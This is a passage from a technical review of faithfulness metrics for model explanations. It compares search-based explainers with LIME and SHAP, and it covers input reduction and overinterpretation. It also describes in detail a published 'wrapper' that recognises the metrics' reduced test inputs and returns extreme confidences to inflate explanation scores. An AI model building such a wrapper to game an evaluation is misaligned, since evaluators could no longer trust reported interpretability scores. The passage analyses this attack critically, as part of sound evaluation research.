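If the search had merely fitted the quirks of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, its rankings should do badly on related metrics. Zhou and Shah checked this with four others:

- **Removals to flip:** the share of words that the evaluator has to remove, in ranked order, before the predicted label changes (lower is better).
- **Top-word flips:** how often removing the top-ranked word is enough to change the label (higher is better).
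- **Deletion correlation:** the rank correlation between the attribution scores and the effects of removing each word separately (higher is better).
- **Insertion correlation:** how steadily confidence rises as words return to an empty text, least important first (higher is better).

| Explainer | Removals to flip | Top-word flips | Deletion correlation | Insertion correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
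| Beam search | **25.2%** | 25.0% | 0.438 | 0.423 |
| LIME | 28.1% | 25.5% | 0.527 | 0.342 |
| SHAP | 36.1% | 23.0% | 0.369 | 0.458 |
| Integrated gradients | 39.6% | 16.9% | 0.369 | 0.468 |
| Occlusion | 40.6% | **26.4%** | **1.000** | 0.396 |
| Gradient | 54.5% | 10.5% | 0.162 | 0.521 |
| Random ranking | 72.3% | 3.4% | 0.004 | **0.599** |

The search's best result was on removals to flip, the metric most like comprehensiveness. Both measure how the model's confidence changes as the evaluator removes words in ranked order. Comprehensiveness is the average drop in confidence, while removals to flip records when confidence drops below 0.5. A ranking that makes confidence fall early will usually do well on both, so this result is only weak evidence against overfitting.

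The search came close to occlusion on top-word flips, and occlusion's 26.4% is the highest possible rate for a model with two classes. LIME beat the search on deletion correlation, which tests words one at a time. This doesn't necessarily mean the search's rankings are flawed, because they also have to reflect the effects of words in groups.

### Why random rankings win on insertion correlation

In the last column of the table, random rankings score better than those from every explainer. Zhou and Shah trace this to words that count against the prediction. These words have negative attribution scores, so they rank lowest and are added back to the text first, which makes confidence fall before it rises. A more accurate ranking makes this dip deeper and scores worse, because the metric rewards a steady rise in confidence.

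Suppose a model's confidence is 0.50 for an empty text, and each of four words changes it by a fixed amount: 0.30, 0.15, 0.05 and −0.10. Ranking the words in that order is correct. Adding them back from lowest-ranked to highest takes confidence from 0.50 to 0.40, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.90, and the insertion correlation is 0.7. A worse ranking moves the negative word to second place. Confidence then goes from 0.50 to 0.55, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.90, and the correlation rises to 0.9. Comprehensiveness is higher for the first ranking, as it should be, at 0.33 compared with 0.25.

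Random rankings scatter the negative words through the text, so on average confidence rises fairly steadily from its value on the empty text to its value on the full text.

The metric is hard to fix. One earlier paper left out words with negative scores, but an explainer could then lower every score until only the top word stayed above zero, and it would get a perfect correlation as long as removing that word reduced confidence. Ranking words by the absolute value of their scores instead barely changed Zhou and Shah's results. They conclude that the metric is a poor measure of explanation quality.

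This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the study by Chan and colleagues, in which a metric of this kind ranked real explainers above random scores in about three quarters of pairs. Zhou and Shah cite that study as overlooking the problem with negative words, but they do not explain why its results were so different.

### Tests with planted evidence

All of these metrics judge an explanation by the model's outputs alone. Zhou and Shah also ran tests in which they knew which words the model had to use. They replaced the label of every review with a random 0 or 1, so the original text could no longer predict it. Then they planted words that gave the new label away and trained models on the altered data. They planted evidence in three ways:

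- **Short additions:** one word at the beginning or end of the text, such as "awful" for label 0 or "brilliant" for label 1.
- **Long additions:** a sentence in the same places, such as "A total waste of time." or "This is a great movie!"
- **Replacements:** changes to common words throughout the text. For example, "a", "an" and "the" all became "a" for label 0 and "the" for label 1. These changes affected 27% of words on average.

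In the symmetric version of each test, the researchers altered the texts for both labels. In the asymmetric version, they altered only the texts with label 1.

They then measured precision. If a text contains five planted words, precision is the share of those five that the explainer ranks in its top five. (For replacements, every word that belongs to one of the replacement sets counts as planted, even if it did not have to change.)

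| Explainer | Short, symmetric | Short, asymmetric | Long, symmetric | Long, asymmetric | Replacement, symmetric | Replacement, asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | **0.92** | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 1.00 | **0.72** | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| SHAP | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.75 | **0.65** | **0.62** |
| Integrated gradients | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
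| Occlusion | 1.00 | 1.00 | **0.72** | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Gradient | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Random ranking | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

The search was clearly best only on asymmetric long additions. Zhou and Shah's explanation is that this test happens to match what comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure. Texts with label 0 have no added sentence, so removing the added sentence from a text with label 1 produces the kind of text the model learned to label 0. Removing the added words therefore changes the prediction most.

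The match disappears in the symmetric version, where every training text contains an added sentence. Removing "This is a great movie!" produces a kind of text that the model never saw in training, because examples of label 0 contain a different added sentence, such as "A total waste of time." Replacements have a similar problem, because deleting "the" doesn't put "a" in its place.

Even the search's win on asymmetric long additions depends on the measure. Zhou and Shah also recorded how far down the ranking each explainer put the lowest-ranked planted word, as a fraction of the text's length. The search averaged 0.38 on this test, worse than LIME at 0.32 and the gradient explainer at 0.30. It evidently ranked most of the planted sentence at the top but sometimes ranked one of the sentence's words much lower.

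That may not be a mistake. Both measures treat every word of the planted sentence as evidence, but a model could recognise "This is a great movie!" from "great movie" and ignore "This". In the symmetric replacement test, a single "the" is enough to reveal label 1, so the model can predict the label without using the other altered words. These tests establish only which words the model could have used.

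The gradient explainer had the worst comp-suff difference of the five standard explainers, but it did surprisingly well on symmetric long additions. It had higher precision than the search, and its lowest-ranked planted word was nearer the top than any other explainer's. Zhou and Shah suspect another mismatch between the metrics and the test. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency may also undervalue gradient explanations. The results can't settle this, because Zhou and Shah measured the comp-suff difference on a different model from those used in the planted-word tests.

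### Search against LIME on a fixed budget

Hase and colleagues compared searches with standard explainers on longer texts and more datasets. They used ten BERT models for each dataset and 500 test examples, and gave each method about 1,000 passes through the network per explanation. They also repeated the comparison on models they trained partly on reduced inputs. The table gives results for LIME, random search and their own parallel local search. Scores are in points (hundredths of a probability).

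| Dataset | Training | Sufficiency: LIME | Random | Local | Comprehensiveness: LIME | Random | Local |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | standard | 20.00 | −1.54 | −1.65 | 82.18 | 87.36 | 87.95 |
| | reduced inputs | 27.08 | 15.38 | 14.16 | 75.34 | 84.63 | 86.18 |
| BoolQ | standard | 2.15 | −0.58 | −1.17 | 52.02 | 55.78 | 72.78 |
| | reduced inputs | −1.56 | −2.51 | −3.52 | 36.25 | 31.62 | 47.80 |
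| Evidence Inference | standard | −16.07 | −17.05 | −20.76 | 47.60 | 42.81 | 56.31 |
| | reduced inputs | −14.92 | −12.69 | −20.33 | 33.97 | 26.48 | 38.71 |
| FEVER | standard | −0.24 | −1.51 | −2.04 | 33.86 | 32.47 | 37.72 |
| | reduced inputs | 0.39 | −1.24 | −3.66 | 22.06 | 18.84 | 24.07 |
| MultiRC | standard | −5.20 | −7.42 | −10.17 | 39.75 | 35.29 | 39.95 |
| | reduced inputs | −5.90 | −5.97 | −9.77 | 28.57 | 22.19 | 26.96 |

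Parallel local search beat random search in every row, and it beat LIME everywhere except on comprehensiveness for the retrained MultiRC models.

Random search beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. LIME uses its runs to fit a linear model and doesn't test whether other sets would score better than the one it proposes. Scoring sets directly on the metric can therefore make up for choosing them at random. However, LIME beat random search on comprehensiveness in seven of ten comparisons.

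The searches had a larger total budget than LIME. They got 1,000 passes for each of the four set sizes, while LIME used about 1,000 to produce one ranking for all four. Hase and colleagues also ran the searches with 250 passes per size, including on SST-2. With that smaller budget, a search method did significantly better than LIME in 15 of 24 comparisons, and LIME did significantly better in 8.

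Most of LIME's wins were on comprehensiveness for long texts. On the standard FEVER models, for example, LIME scored 33.86, random search 29.13 and parallel local search 25.81. Hase and colleagues suggest that LIME may be the best choice for comprehensiveness when computation is very limited and users want explanations of several sizes.

The searches achieved nearly the best possible scores on very short texts. For the 500 shortest SST-2 examples, Hase and colleagues could test every possible set. On standard models, the best possible comprehensiveness was 56.29. Parallel local search reached 56.28, while LIME reached 52.42, or 93% of the maximum.

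Hase and colleagues ran separate searches to optimise sufficiency and comprehensiveness, and scored each resulting explanation on the metric it was optimised for, so these experiments do not test whether the explanations overfit.

### Worse scores on retrained models

On SNLI, training on reduced inputs worsened the sufficiency of parallel local search from −1.65 to 14.16. The search could usually find a few words that kept a standard model's confidence as high as on the full text, but the retrained models were on average 14 points less confident on the best words it found than on the full text. Comprehensiveness fell on all five datasets, by as much as 25 points on BoolQ.

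Hase and colleagues explain that unfamiliar inputs make the metrics easier to optimise because more sets of words can push a model's confidence towards 0 or 1. A model trained on inputs with missing words should also be less confident when given only a few words. Hase and colleagues argue that it would be wrong to prefer the standard models as "more easily explained", since their better scores partly reflect behaviour that nobody trained them to have.

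The change was not always for the worse. On BoolQ and FEVER, parallel local search had slightly better sufficiency on the retrained models.

Retraining also reduced the gap between parallel local search and LIME in seven of the ten comparisons. On SNLI, the search's lead in sufficiency fell from 21.65 points to 12.92, and on BoolQ its lead in comprehensiveness fell from 20.76 points to 11.55. Some of the search's advantage on standard models may therefore come from unfamiliar inputs. But most comprehensiveness scores shrank considerably, so one would expect somewhat smaller gaps between them. The search also kept a lead in nine of the ten comparisons.

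### Recent results on images

Researchers have since optimised image explanations for insertion (higher is better) and deletion (lower is better), with mixed results on other metrics.

Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, optimise insertion alone with a method called EQO. It adjusts masks that keep different proportions of an image and averages them into a single ranking of pixels. On 3,000 images classified by ResNet50, EQO scored 0.849 for insertion, while the best of eleven existing explainers scored 0.566. But it did worse than all eleven on deletion, scoring 0.207. The pixels EQO found were enough for the prediction, but removing them early did not destroy it, presumably because the rest of the image still supported it.

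Integrated gradients had the opposite problem, with the best deletion score of the eleven (0.065) but the worst insertion score (0.154). Optimising one score therefore does not guarantee a good result on the other, which is a good reason to search for explanations that optimise the difference between the two, as Zhou and Shah did.

Zhang and McMillan also tried constraining EQO to stop it from exploiting the classifier. One version blocks mask changes that would activate neurons left inactive by the original image. With this constraint, insertion fell to 0.626, still higher than any existing explainer's score, while deletion, which EQO had not optimised, improved greatly to 0.093.

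*Learn to Rank* trains an attribution model, AHA, on both metrics. AHA can produce an attribution for a new image immediately or refine the attribution with a few steps of gradient descent on the same metrics. The paper tests AHA on 50,000 images and averages the scores over black, grey and blurred baselines.

It also reports two metrics that AHA did not optimise. Both multiply each pixel by its attribution score, scaled between 0 and 1, so that areas with low scores go dark. One is the average percentage drop in confidence, and the other is the share of images for which confidence rises. The table shows some of the results for one vision transformer.

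| Method | Insertion minus deletion | Average drop (lower is better) | Images with a rise (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AHA, three refinement steps | **0.527** | 12.5% | 42.3% |
| TIS | 0.496 | **11.2%** | **45.6%** |
| AHA, no refinement | 0.473 | 15.9% | 36.8% |
| Walker and colleagues' search | 0.456 | 48.7% | 13.3% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.369 | 22.9% | 33.4% |

TIS, which removes groups of patches and does not optimise insertion or deletion, scored better than refined AHA on both of the other metrics. The gap was small, and on a second vision transformer refined AHA had the smallest average drop of all the methods.

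Walker and colleagues' method did much worse on the two new metrics, even though it was designed to score well on insertion and deletion. It tends to highlight very small areas, such as an elephant's tusks, so multiplying the image by its attributions probably leaves most of the picture dark. This does not lower insertion and deletion scores, which depend only on how the attributions rank the pixels.

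The method also lost to TIS on insertion minus deletion, even though it optimises those metrics. One possible reason is that Walker and colleagues' search uses only blurred and black images as baselines, whereas *Learn to Rank* scores every method with all three baselines.

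## Whether the search exploits the model instead of explaining it

A classifier outputs some confidence for any text, including fragments unlike anything in its training data. On some fragments the confidence will be high for reasons unrelated to how the model handled the full text. A search that tests hundreds of fragments and keeps the highest-scoring one will tend to select such fragments. The resulting explanation would consist of words that make the model confident on their own but don't account for its original prediction.

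The risk of exploiting the model grows with the number of word sets the search tests. Suppose 1,000 sets carry equally good evidence, and the model's confidence on them varies only by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the variations are independent and normally distributed, the best set will score about 0.16 above the average, and this will count as an improvement. Real sets share words, so the gain would probably be smaller. LIME and SHAP largely avoid the problem because, as Zhou and Shah point out, they average each word's contribution over many partial sentences.

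Building a ranking also limits how much a search can gain from a fragment that scores well by accident. In a 19-word sentence, a fragment that raises the gap at one cut-off by 0.5 adds only 0.5/20 = 0.025 to the comp-suff difference. To gain much more, the beam search would need such accidents at many cut-offs, with each set of words containing the previous one. Hase and colleagues search separately for each of four set sizes, so one such fragment would improve their score by 0.5/4 = 0.125.

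Zhou and Shah compare this kind of exploitation to an adversarial attack, which makes a small change to an input to alter the model's prediction. The comparison fits comprehensiveness best, since the search similarly removes a few words to destroy a prediction. Sufficiency is closer to "rubbish examples", inputs that a model classifies confidently but that people would not assign to any class.

### What input reduction leaves behind

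Much of the evidence that the search exploits the model comes from Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*. Their procedure, input reduction, repeatedly deletes the word that seems least important, as long as the prediction stays the same. The remaining words should be the important ones. They estimated importance from gradients and used a beam search to find the shortest possible fragments.

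They tested three tasks: SQuAD, where a model answers questions about a passage; VQA, where it answers questions about an image; and SNLI. They shortened the questions and, in SNLI, the second sentence of each pair, but left the passages, images and first sentences complete.

On average, 2.3 words remained for SQuAD and VQA, and 1.5 for SNLI. Confidence fell slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rose on VQA. In one SQuAD example, the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did". The model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

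Feng and colleagues then took 200 examples per task that the model had answered correctly and gave the original and reduced versions to different groups of crowd workers. They also asked workers to choose between each reduced text and one of the same length made by deleting words at random.

| Task | Human accuracy, original | Human accuracy, reduced | Workers preferring the reduced text to the random one |
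|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.6 | 31.7 | 53.7% |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.4 | 27.7 | 42.3% |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.4 | 52.7 | 50.6% |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.2 | 60.6 | 49.9% |
| VQA | 76.1 | 40.6 | 61.6% |

The SQuAD accuracies are F1 scores, which measure overlap with the correct answer, and the others are percentages. The model gave the right answer to every reduced example because the procedure never allowed its answer to change. People did much worse, though not in every case. Averaged over the three SNLI classes, their accuracy fell from 69% to 47%, still better than guessing among three options.

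These results show that people can't make sense of the fragments, but not that the model ignored the deleted words in the full question. One SQuAD question asks where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, and the passage describes the arrangements of two teams. Input reduction deletes "Broncos" first. Nobody could then answer the question, yet the model's confidence stays around 0.9. Feng and colleagues blame the model for this, not the explanation method. Occlusion would have revealed the same fault by giving "Broncos" a low score, so in this case the strange result does reflect how the model handled the full question.

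Later deletions are less informative. In another example, removing one other word changed "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important. A word's role in a fragment can therefore be quite different from its role in the full text.

Input reduction also searches only for words that are enough to keep the prediction, whereas Zhou and Shah's search gives equal weight to what happens when those words are missing. The model's confidence is 0.91 with "did" alone, but presumably stays near 0.78 when "did" is deleted from the full question. Ranking "did" first would then produce a gap of only about 0.13 between the two at that cut-off. Feng and colleagues' results are therefore more worrying for searches that optimise sufficiency alone.

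### Image classifiers that need 5% of the pixels

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, turned the idea of sufficiency into an explanation method. A sufficient input subset is a smallest set of features $S$ for which

$$f(S) \ge \tau$$

where $\tau$ is a chosen confidence threshold. Their search starts with the full input and repeatedly masks the feature whose loss lowers confidence least. When nothing is left, it restores features in reverse order until confidence reaches the threshold. It then sets this subset aside and looks for another among the remaining features, until those can no longer reach the threshold.

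In one beer review, the search found three subsets with no words in common, each sufficient for the model to predict a positive opinion of the aroma. Reporting only one would leave the explanation incomplete, even if none was an accident. Carter and colleagues therefore attribute the prediction to the whole collection. They also warn that searching for a small set whose removal changes the decision can produce "adversarial artifacts", and present sufficient subsets as an alternative.

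The same researchers later found that sufficient subsets can look just as strange. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) used CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. The researchers kept the last 5% of pixels remaining in the search and replaced the rest with the average pixel value. A ResNet18 classifier was 94.8% accurate on these fragments, compared with 95.2% on full images and 10.1% on random 5% subsets. Four people shown fragments of this size averaged 19.2% accuracy.

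On ImageNet, a larger dataset of photographs, about 9% of an image's pixels were enough on average for 90% confidence. These pixels were often near the border, outside the object. For a pizza, they followed the plate and the table, and for a traffic light, they were in the sky. Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation, meaning that a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in regions without meaningful content.

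"Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies" distinguishes overinterpretation from adversarial examples because the remaining pixels are unmodified. The search could still be exploiting the model, because replacing the other 95% of an image is a large modification. Scattered pixels on a uniform background form edges and patterns that the original did not contain.

Carter and colleagues' better argument comes from training new classifiers on the fragments alone. ResNet18 models trained this way reached 95.0% accuracy on test fragments, while models trained on random 5% subsets reached only 51.3%. Fragments found with one architecture could also train another. They conclude that the fragments contain real statistical patterns of the dataset.

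But the search had selected pixels that supported the first model's predicted class, in both the training and test images. The choice of pixels may therefore reveal the class, and a new model could learn to predict the class from that choice. High accuracy after retraining does not show that the first model relied on the same pixels when it saw the whole image.

Some of the patterns in the fragments come from the search rather than from the network. One network's pixels clustered along the bottom edge of the image, which Carter and colleagues traced to the way the search broke ties.

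### What a negative sufficiency score means

Sufficiency is negative when the model is more confident on the fragment than on the whole input. For "did", it is 0.78 − 0.91 = −0.13. On CIFAR-10, the average sufficiency of the 5% fragments was between −0.012 and −0.035, depending on the network. The whole input always has a sufficiency of zero, so these fragments score better as explanations than the whole input does.

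This is odd for an explanation of the model's 0.78 confidence, because "did" alone gives a confidence the model never had on the full question. The cause may still be harmless, as when a search drops evidence against the prediction, such as "although slightly cursory" in the positive film review. The score does not distinguish this case from a fragment that triggers a quirk of the model.

The size of a negative score doesn't measure exploitation either. Confidence can't exceed 1, so sufficiency can't fall below $f(x) - 1$. Hase and colleagues' parallel local search averaged −20.76 points on Evidence Inference, where a model judges the effects of medical treatments from trial reports. That average requires the model's mean confidence on the full reports to have been at most 0.79. The model's accuracy was about 59%, so low confidence would be reasonable, and low confidence allows large negative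 scores.

If unfamiliar inputs caused the negative scores, training on reduced inputs should remove them. After such training, the search's average score became positive on SNLI and SST-2 but stayed negative on BoolQ, Evidence Inference, FEVER and MultiRC, and it hardly changed on Evidence Inference. Texts in these four datasets are longer, from about 120 words to more than 480, so a search can leave out a lot of conflicting or distracting material. Leaving out this material therefore seems a more plausible explanation for the negative scores on these four datasets.

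However, the retrained models had seen only random reductions, and the choice of reductions can matter. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned their models to be uncertain on the fragments that input reduction had produced. A question that had been reduced to "did" was then reduced to "spend Astor money on ?", and the average reduced SQuAD question grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words. Human accuracy on the reduced questions rose from 31.7 to 51.6, while the model's accuracy on normal questions did not get worse. Fine-tuning on random fragments of the same lengths did not lengthen the reduced texts.

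The comparison with Hase and colleagues is indirect because they trained their models to predict the original label from a fragment, not to be uncertain about it. Still, training on random fragments may leave many of the accidental predictions that a search can find.

Carton and colleagues count negative scores as zero, which removes the reward for exceeding the model's original confidence. A search could still choose a fragment that matches that confidence by accident.

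### Two tests of the beam search

To test whether the search exploits the model, Zhou and Shah converted each explanation to ranks from 1 to $L$, added normally distributed noise with standard deviation $s$ to each rank, and computed the metrics again. If the search ranks a word highly because of its effect in one particular partial sentence, a slightly different order should remove the explanation's advantage on the metrics.

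At $s = 4$, the highest noise level discussed, the noise swaps neighbouring words 43% of the time, words five places apart 19% of the time and words ten places apart 4% of the time. As the noise increased, the search's scores worsened slightly faster than those of other explainers on comprehensiveness and on the share of removals needed to flip the label, and at about the same rate on the other metrics. Even at $s = 4$, the search scored best on the first two metrics.

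The test would expose a ranking that worked only in its exact order. It would miss a word that triggers the model in most fragments of the sentence, because moderate noise usually leaves that word near the top. It would also miss a general weakness in how the model handles texts with deleted words, because every noisy ranking gives the same model more of these texts.

The slightly faster decline is hard to interpret. A ranking near the maximum has much more room to get worse than to improve, so Zhou and Shah expect it to fall faster even without exploitation. But they have no estimate of how fast a sound ranking of equal quality would fall. They also suggest making the search optimise for robustness to noise, but then passing this test would no longer be independent evidence.

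Their second test uses people's scores for each word in SST, the dataset of film-review sentences, from 0 (very negative) to 1 (very positive). For each sentence, Zhou and Shah computed the rank correlation between these scores and the attributions for the positive class. They left out the gradient explainer because its attributions can't be negative. No explainer agreed very closely with the human scores, but the beam search came second, after LIME.

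A search that regularly promoted words like "the" and demoted "beautiful" should do badly on this test. However, the correlation covers the whole sentence, so a single bad choice at the top lowers it only slightly. If a ranking of 19 words matched the human order and the search moved the middle word to first place, the correlation would fall only from 1 to 0.92.

The test also assumes that the classifier mainly uses words that people find positive or negative. Zhou and Shah defend this assumption by noting that the model is accurate and they know of no shortcuts in the dataset. If the model did use a shortcut, a faithful explanation would lose points for revealing it. Even a classifier that interprets reviews correctly can depart from the word scores, because "bad" counts in favour of a film when it follows "not".

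Both tests use one RoBERTa model and sentences that average 19 words. A longer text gives a search many more fragments to choose from, and a 19-word film review often contains an obvious sentiment word that any reasonable explainer will find. The results are reassuring for this setting, but they don't refute the findings on SQuAD questions or photographs.

### When a nonsensical explanation is correct

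Carter and colleagues instead conclude from their fragments that if a classifier relies on meaningless patterns, a faithful explanation should show them. An explainer that favours sensible-looking regions would hide the problem. They mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on rulers in the photographs, which were present when a dermatologist already suspected cancer.

Some of their results on nearly complete images support this view. When they trained and tested ResNet18 with a random 20% of pixels blanked out in every image, the sufficient subsets became larger. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 95.2% to 94.2% compared with training and testing on full images, but accuracy on blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted ones rose from 75.1% to 80.4%. These changes would be less expected if the small fragments mattered only when most of the image was missing. But dropping pixels could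 also improve robustness in some unrelated way.

Testing the fragments on a second ResNet18 that differed from the first only in its random seed did not separate the two readings. The second model classified the first one's fragments with 25.8% accuracy, compared with the first model's 94.8%. Carter and colleagues take this to mean that the training data allow many different rules and that each network learns its own, but an accidental fragment would also fail on other networks.

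A fragment that does transfer to another model is easier to interpret. When Feng and colleagues gave 150 reduced SNLI sentences to a model with a different architecture, it made the same prediction 81.3% of the time, probably because both models had learned the same pattern from the data. Feng and colleagues note that the second sentences in SNLI contain artefacts that let a model predict the label without the first sentence. A single word might preserve such an artefact.

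Since failure on another seed is ambiguous, it also helps to test a fragment in different contexts within the same model. An existing explainer, Anchors, looks for features that almost always preserve the prediction when the rest of the input varies. In Hase and colleagues' experiments on standard SNLI models, its sufficiency was worse than that of parallel local search, at 11.93 points against −1.65. Some of that gap may come from requiring stability. Some may come from a less effective search, since Anchors spends part of its 1,000 runs checking each candidate in different contexts.

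Changing the removal operator would be another useful check. Zhou and Shah only deleted words, although deletion disturbs RoBERTa's predictions on this kind of review more than the attention mask does. If the search kept its lead over LIME when the same rankings were scored with the attention mask, quirks in how the model handles deletion could not be the main reason for that lead. Carter and colleagues (2018) found that masking features with average values or with random values from the data changed predictions by roughly the same amount, which is mildly reassuring for their method.

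If the lead disappeared, the search might have exploited deletion, or the two operators might measure different things. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes how accepted faithfulness criteria can rank two explanations of the same prediction in opposite orders.

Training on reduced inputs removes some of the accidents, but it can't show how the original model reached its answers. After Feng and colleagues fine-tuned their SQuAD model, it needed the words "spend Astor money on ?" to keep its answer. The original model may have answered the full question without using most of those words.

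## Raising the score by changing the model

A search raises the score by changing only the ranking. A developer can also raise it by keeping the ranking and changing how the model responds to incomplete inputs. Both metrics depend on the model's confidence on reduced texts. People normally give a classifier whole texts, so this confidence can change a lot without visibly affecting its predictions.

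### A wrapper that recognises the test

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, demonstrated this with a wrapper, a program that sits around an existing classifier and decides which output to return. They built it in these steps:

1. Choose a classifier and an explainer, and treat the top 10% of the words in each text as the explanation.
2. Make three versions of every training text: the whole text, the explanation alone, and the text without the explanation.
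3. Train a second model, the detector, to recognise which version it is reading. For a reduced text, it must also work out which label the classifier gave to the whole text. With two labels, this makes five categories.
4. When a new input arrives, run the detector first. If it reports a whole text, return the classifier's normal output.
5. If it reports an explanation alone, return a confidence of 1 in the label it has worked out. If it reports a text without its explanation, return a confidence of 0 in that label.

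In one of their examples, a classifier gives "I like this movie. The acting is great." a 0.7 probability of being positive. It gives 0.8 to the explanation, "like acting is great", and 0.4 to the remaining words. Comprehensiveness is therefore 0.3 and sufficiency is −0.1. The wrapper changes 0.8 to 1 and 0.4 to 0, which improves comprehensiveness to 0.7 and sufficiency to −0.3. (Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign of sufficiency, so their figures are converted here.)

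No explanation could score better on this text. If the confidence on the whole text is $c$, comprehensiveness can't exceed $c$ and sufficiency can't fall below $c - 1$, so the difference between them can't exceed 1. The wrapper reaches all three limits whenever the detector is right. If the detector gets the label wrong, the wrapper raises the confidence it should have lowered, and the score is much worse.

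### Results with BERT

Hsia and colleagues used BERT for both the classifiers and the detectors, and trained a new detector for each explainer. The table shows their results on film reviews (Movies) and on BoolQ, the dataset of yes/no questions. Each cell gives the score without the wrapper, then with it.

| Dataset | Explanation | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
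| Movies | Attention | 0.18 → 0.89 | 0.11 → 0.09 | 0.07 → 0.80 |
| | Integrated gradients | 0.26 → 0.83 | 0.08 → 0.09 | 0.18 → 0.74 |
| | LIME | 0.38 → 0.82 | 0.01 → 0.00 | 0.37 → 0.82 |
| BoolQ | Attention | 0.05 → 0.59 | 0.01 → −0.16 | 0.04 → 0.75 |
| | Integrated gradients | 0.03 → 0.73 | 0.00 → −0.25 | 0.04 → 0.98 |
| | LIME | 0.09 → 0.73 | −0.08 → −0.26 | 0.16 → 1.00 |
| | Random words | 0.01 → 0.65 | 0.06 → −0.12 | −0.05 → 0.77 |

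Averaged over the four kinds of explanation, the wrapper raised comprehensiveness by 0.59 on Movies and 0.63 on BoolQ. The classifiers' F1 scores, which measure how well they predict the labels, stayed at 92.4 and 58.4. Across all datasets and explainers, the detector recognised 99% of whole texts. Its mistakes lowered F1 slightly on other datasets, at worst from 90.7 to 89.2 on FEVER.

On BoolQ, random words with the wrapper scored far better than LIME without it, and slightly better than attention with its own wrapper. Detector accuracy explains how the wrapped explainers rank. It was 99.8% for LIME, 99.3% for integrated gradients, 92.2% for random words and 91.8% for attention, the same order as their scores. With the wrapper, the score therefore mostly measures how well a detector can recognise an explainer's output.

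The table omits the results for random words on Movies because the published figures can't be right. They are identical to the BoolQ figures, with and without the wrapper, in both the 2023 preprint and the published version. The other results imply that the classifier's average confidence on whole film reviews was about 0.99, so sufficiency could not have fallen below about −0.01, yet the paper reports −0.12. Without these figures, the average gain in comprehensiveness on Movies is still 0.57, but the gain in sufficiency falls from the reported 0.05 to less than 0.01.

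The results have other inconsistencies. Attention and gradients have the same scores on Evidence Inference and FEVER, although these are different datasets. A chart for Movies puts the wrapped model's average confidence at 1.6% without the explanation and 100% with the explanation alone, which would mean higher scores than the table reports. The exact size of the gains is therefore uncertain. The main finding does not depend on the doubtful rows, because the wrapper also worked on MultiRC. There it raised the difference for random words from −0.29 to 0.47, while the best explainer without a wrapper scored 0.11.

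The claim that explanations stay the same holds for random words and for attention weights from the original classifier, but not necessarily for LIME. LIME runs the model on many copies of the text with words missing, and the detector could misclassify some of these as its test cases. LIME's ranking is sure to stay the same only if LIME is applied to the original classifier inside the wrapper.

### What follows for comparisons between models

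The attack shows that a higher score on one model does not prove a better explanation than a lower score on another. Two models can make the same prediction on nearly every full text and have the same words highlighted, while one scores 0.18 and the other 0.89.

Normalising each score against the lowest and highest possible scores, as Edin and colleagues recommend for such comparisons, does not help here. A wrapped explanation gets close to the highest score possible on any model, so its normalised score would be almost perfect.

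The demonstration is limited to a single cut-off, where the reduced texts contain either a tenth or nine tenths of the original and are fairly easy to detect. Zhou and Shah's version of the metrics uses every cut-off, so it includes texts that lack only one word, which would be much harder to tell from whole texts. Hsia and colleagues also acknowledge that detection may fail for explainers whose reduced texts look natural.

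The attack also doesn't show that a search misleads when the model is fixed and nobody has tampered with it. Zhou and Shah's beam search and LIME explained the same classifier, so a change to the model can't account for the gap between their scores. The search could still have exploited accidental quirks of that classifier, but only experiments on unaltered models, such as input reduction, can provide evidence for this.

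A comparison can be unfair even if it uses the same model for every explainer. For example, if a developer trained the detector on attention explanations, attention would have an advantage over LIME. Evaluators therefore also need some assurance that the developer did not tailor the model to one explainer.

### Is the score wrong, or is the model different?

A defender of the metrics can reply that the wrapper creates a new function and that the metrics measure it correctly. The wrapped model's confidence does fall from 0.7 to 0 when "like acting is great" is removed. This fits Hase and colleagues' view that replacing the features causes the fall.

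This reply is right about the arithmetic, so the attack doesn't show that the metric made a false measurement. But people usually want to know how the model reached its prediction for the whole review. Given the whole review, the wrapper only checks that the text is complete and then passes it to the same classifier as before. Since the classifier hasn't changed, the rise from 0.18 to 0.89 can't mean that attention now explains its predictions much better.

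When the highlighted words are chosen at random, a high score gives no reason to highlight them instead of others, even if the check for completeness counts as part of how the model works. The words would then matter in the sense that the text would fail the check without them. But the random choice can't be predicted, so the detector has to respond to the general look of a text with a tenth of its words missing. Removing another random tenth would presumably have much the same effect.

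### Training with the metrics in the loss

Developers can produce a milder version of the same effect without any intention to cheat, by training a classifier to do well on the metrics. Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2021), in *UNIREX*, train a classifier together with an extractor, a model that reads a text and scores its words. (This Chan is not the author of the diagnosticity study.) They add three terms to the usual training loss:

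$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \alpha_c \mathcal{L}_{\text{comp}} + \alpha_s \mathcal{L}_{\text{suff}} + \alpha_p \mathcal{L}_{\text{plaus}}$$

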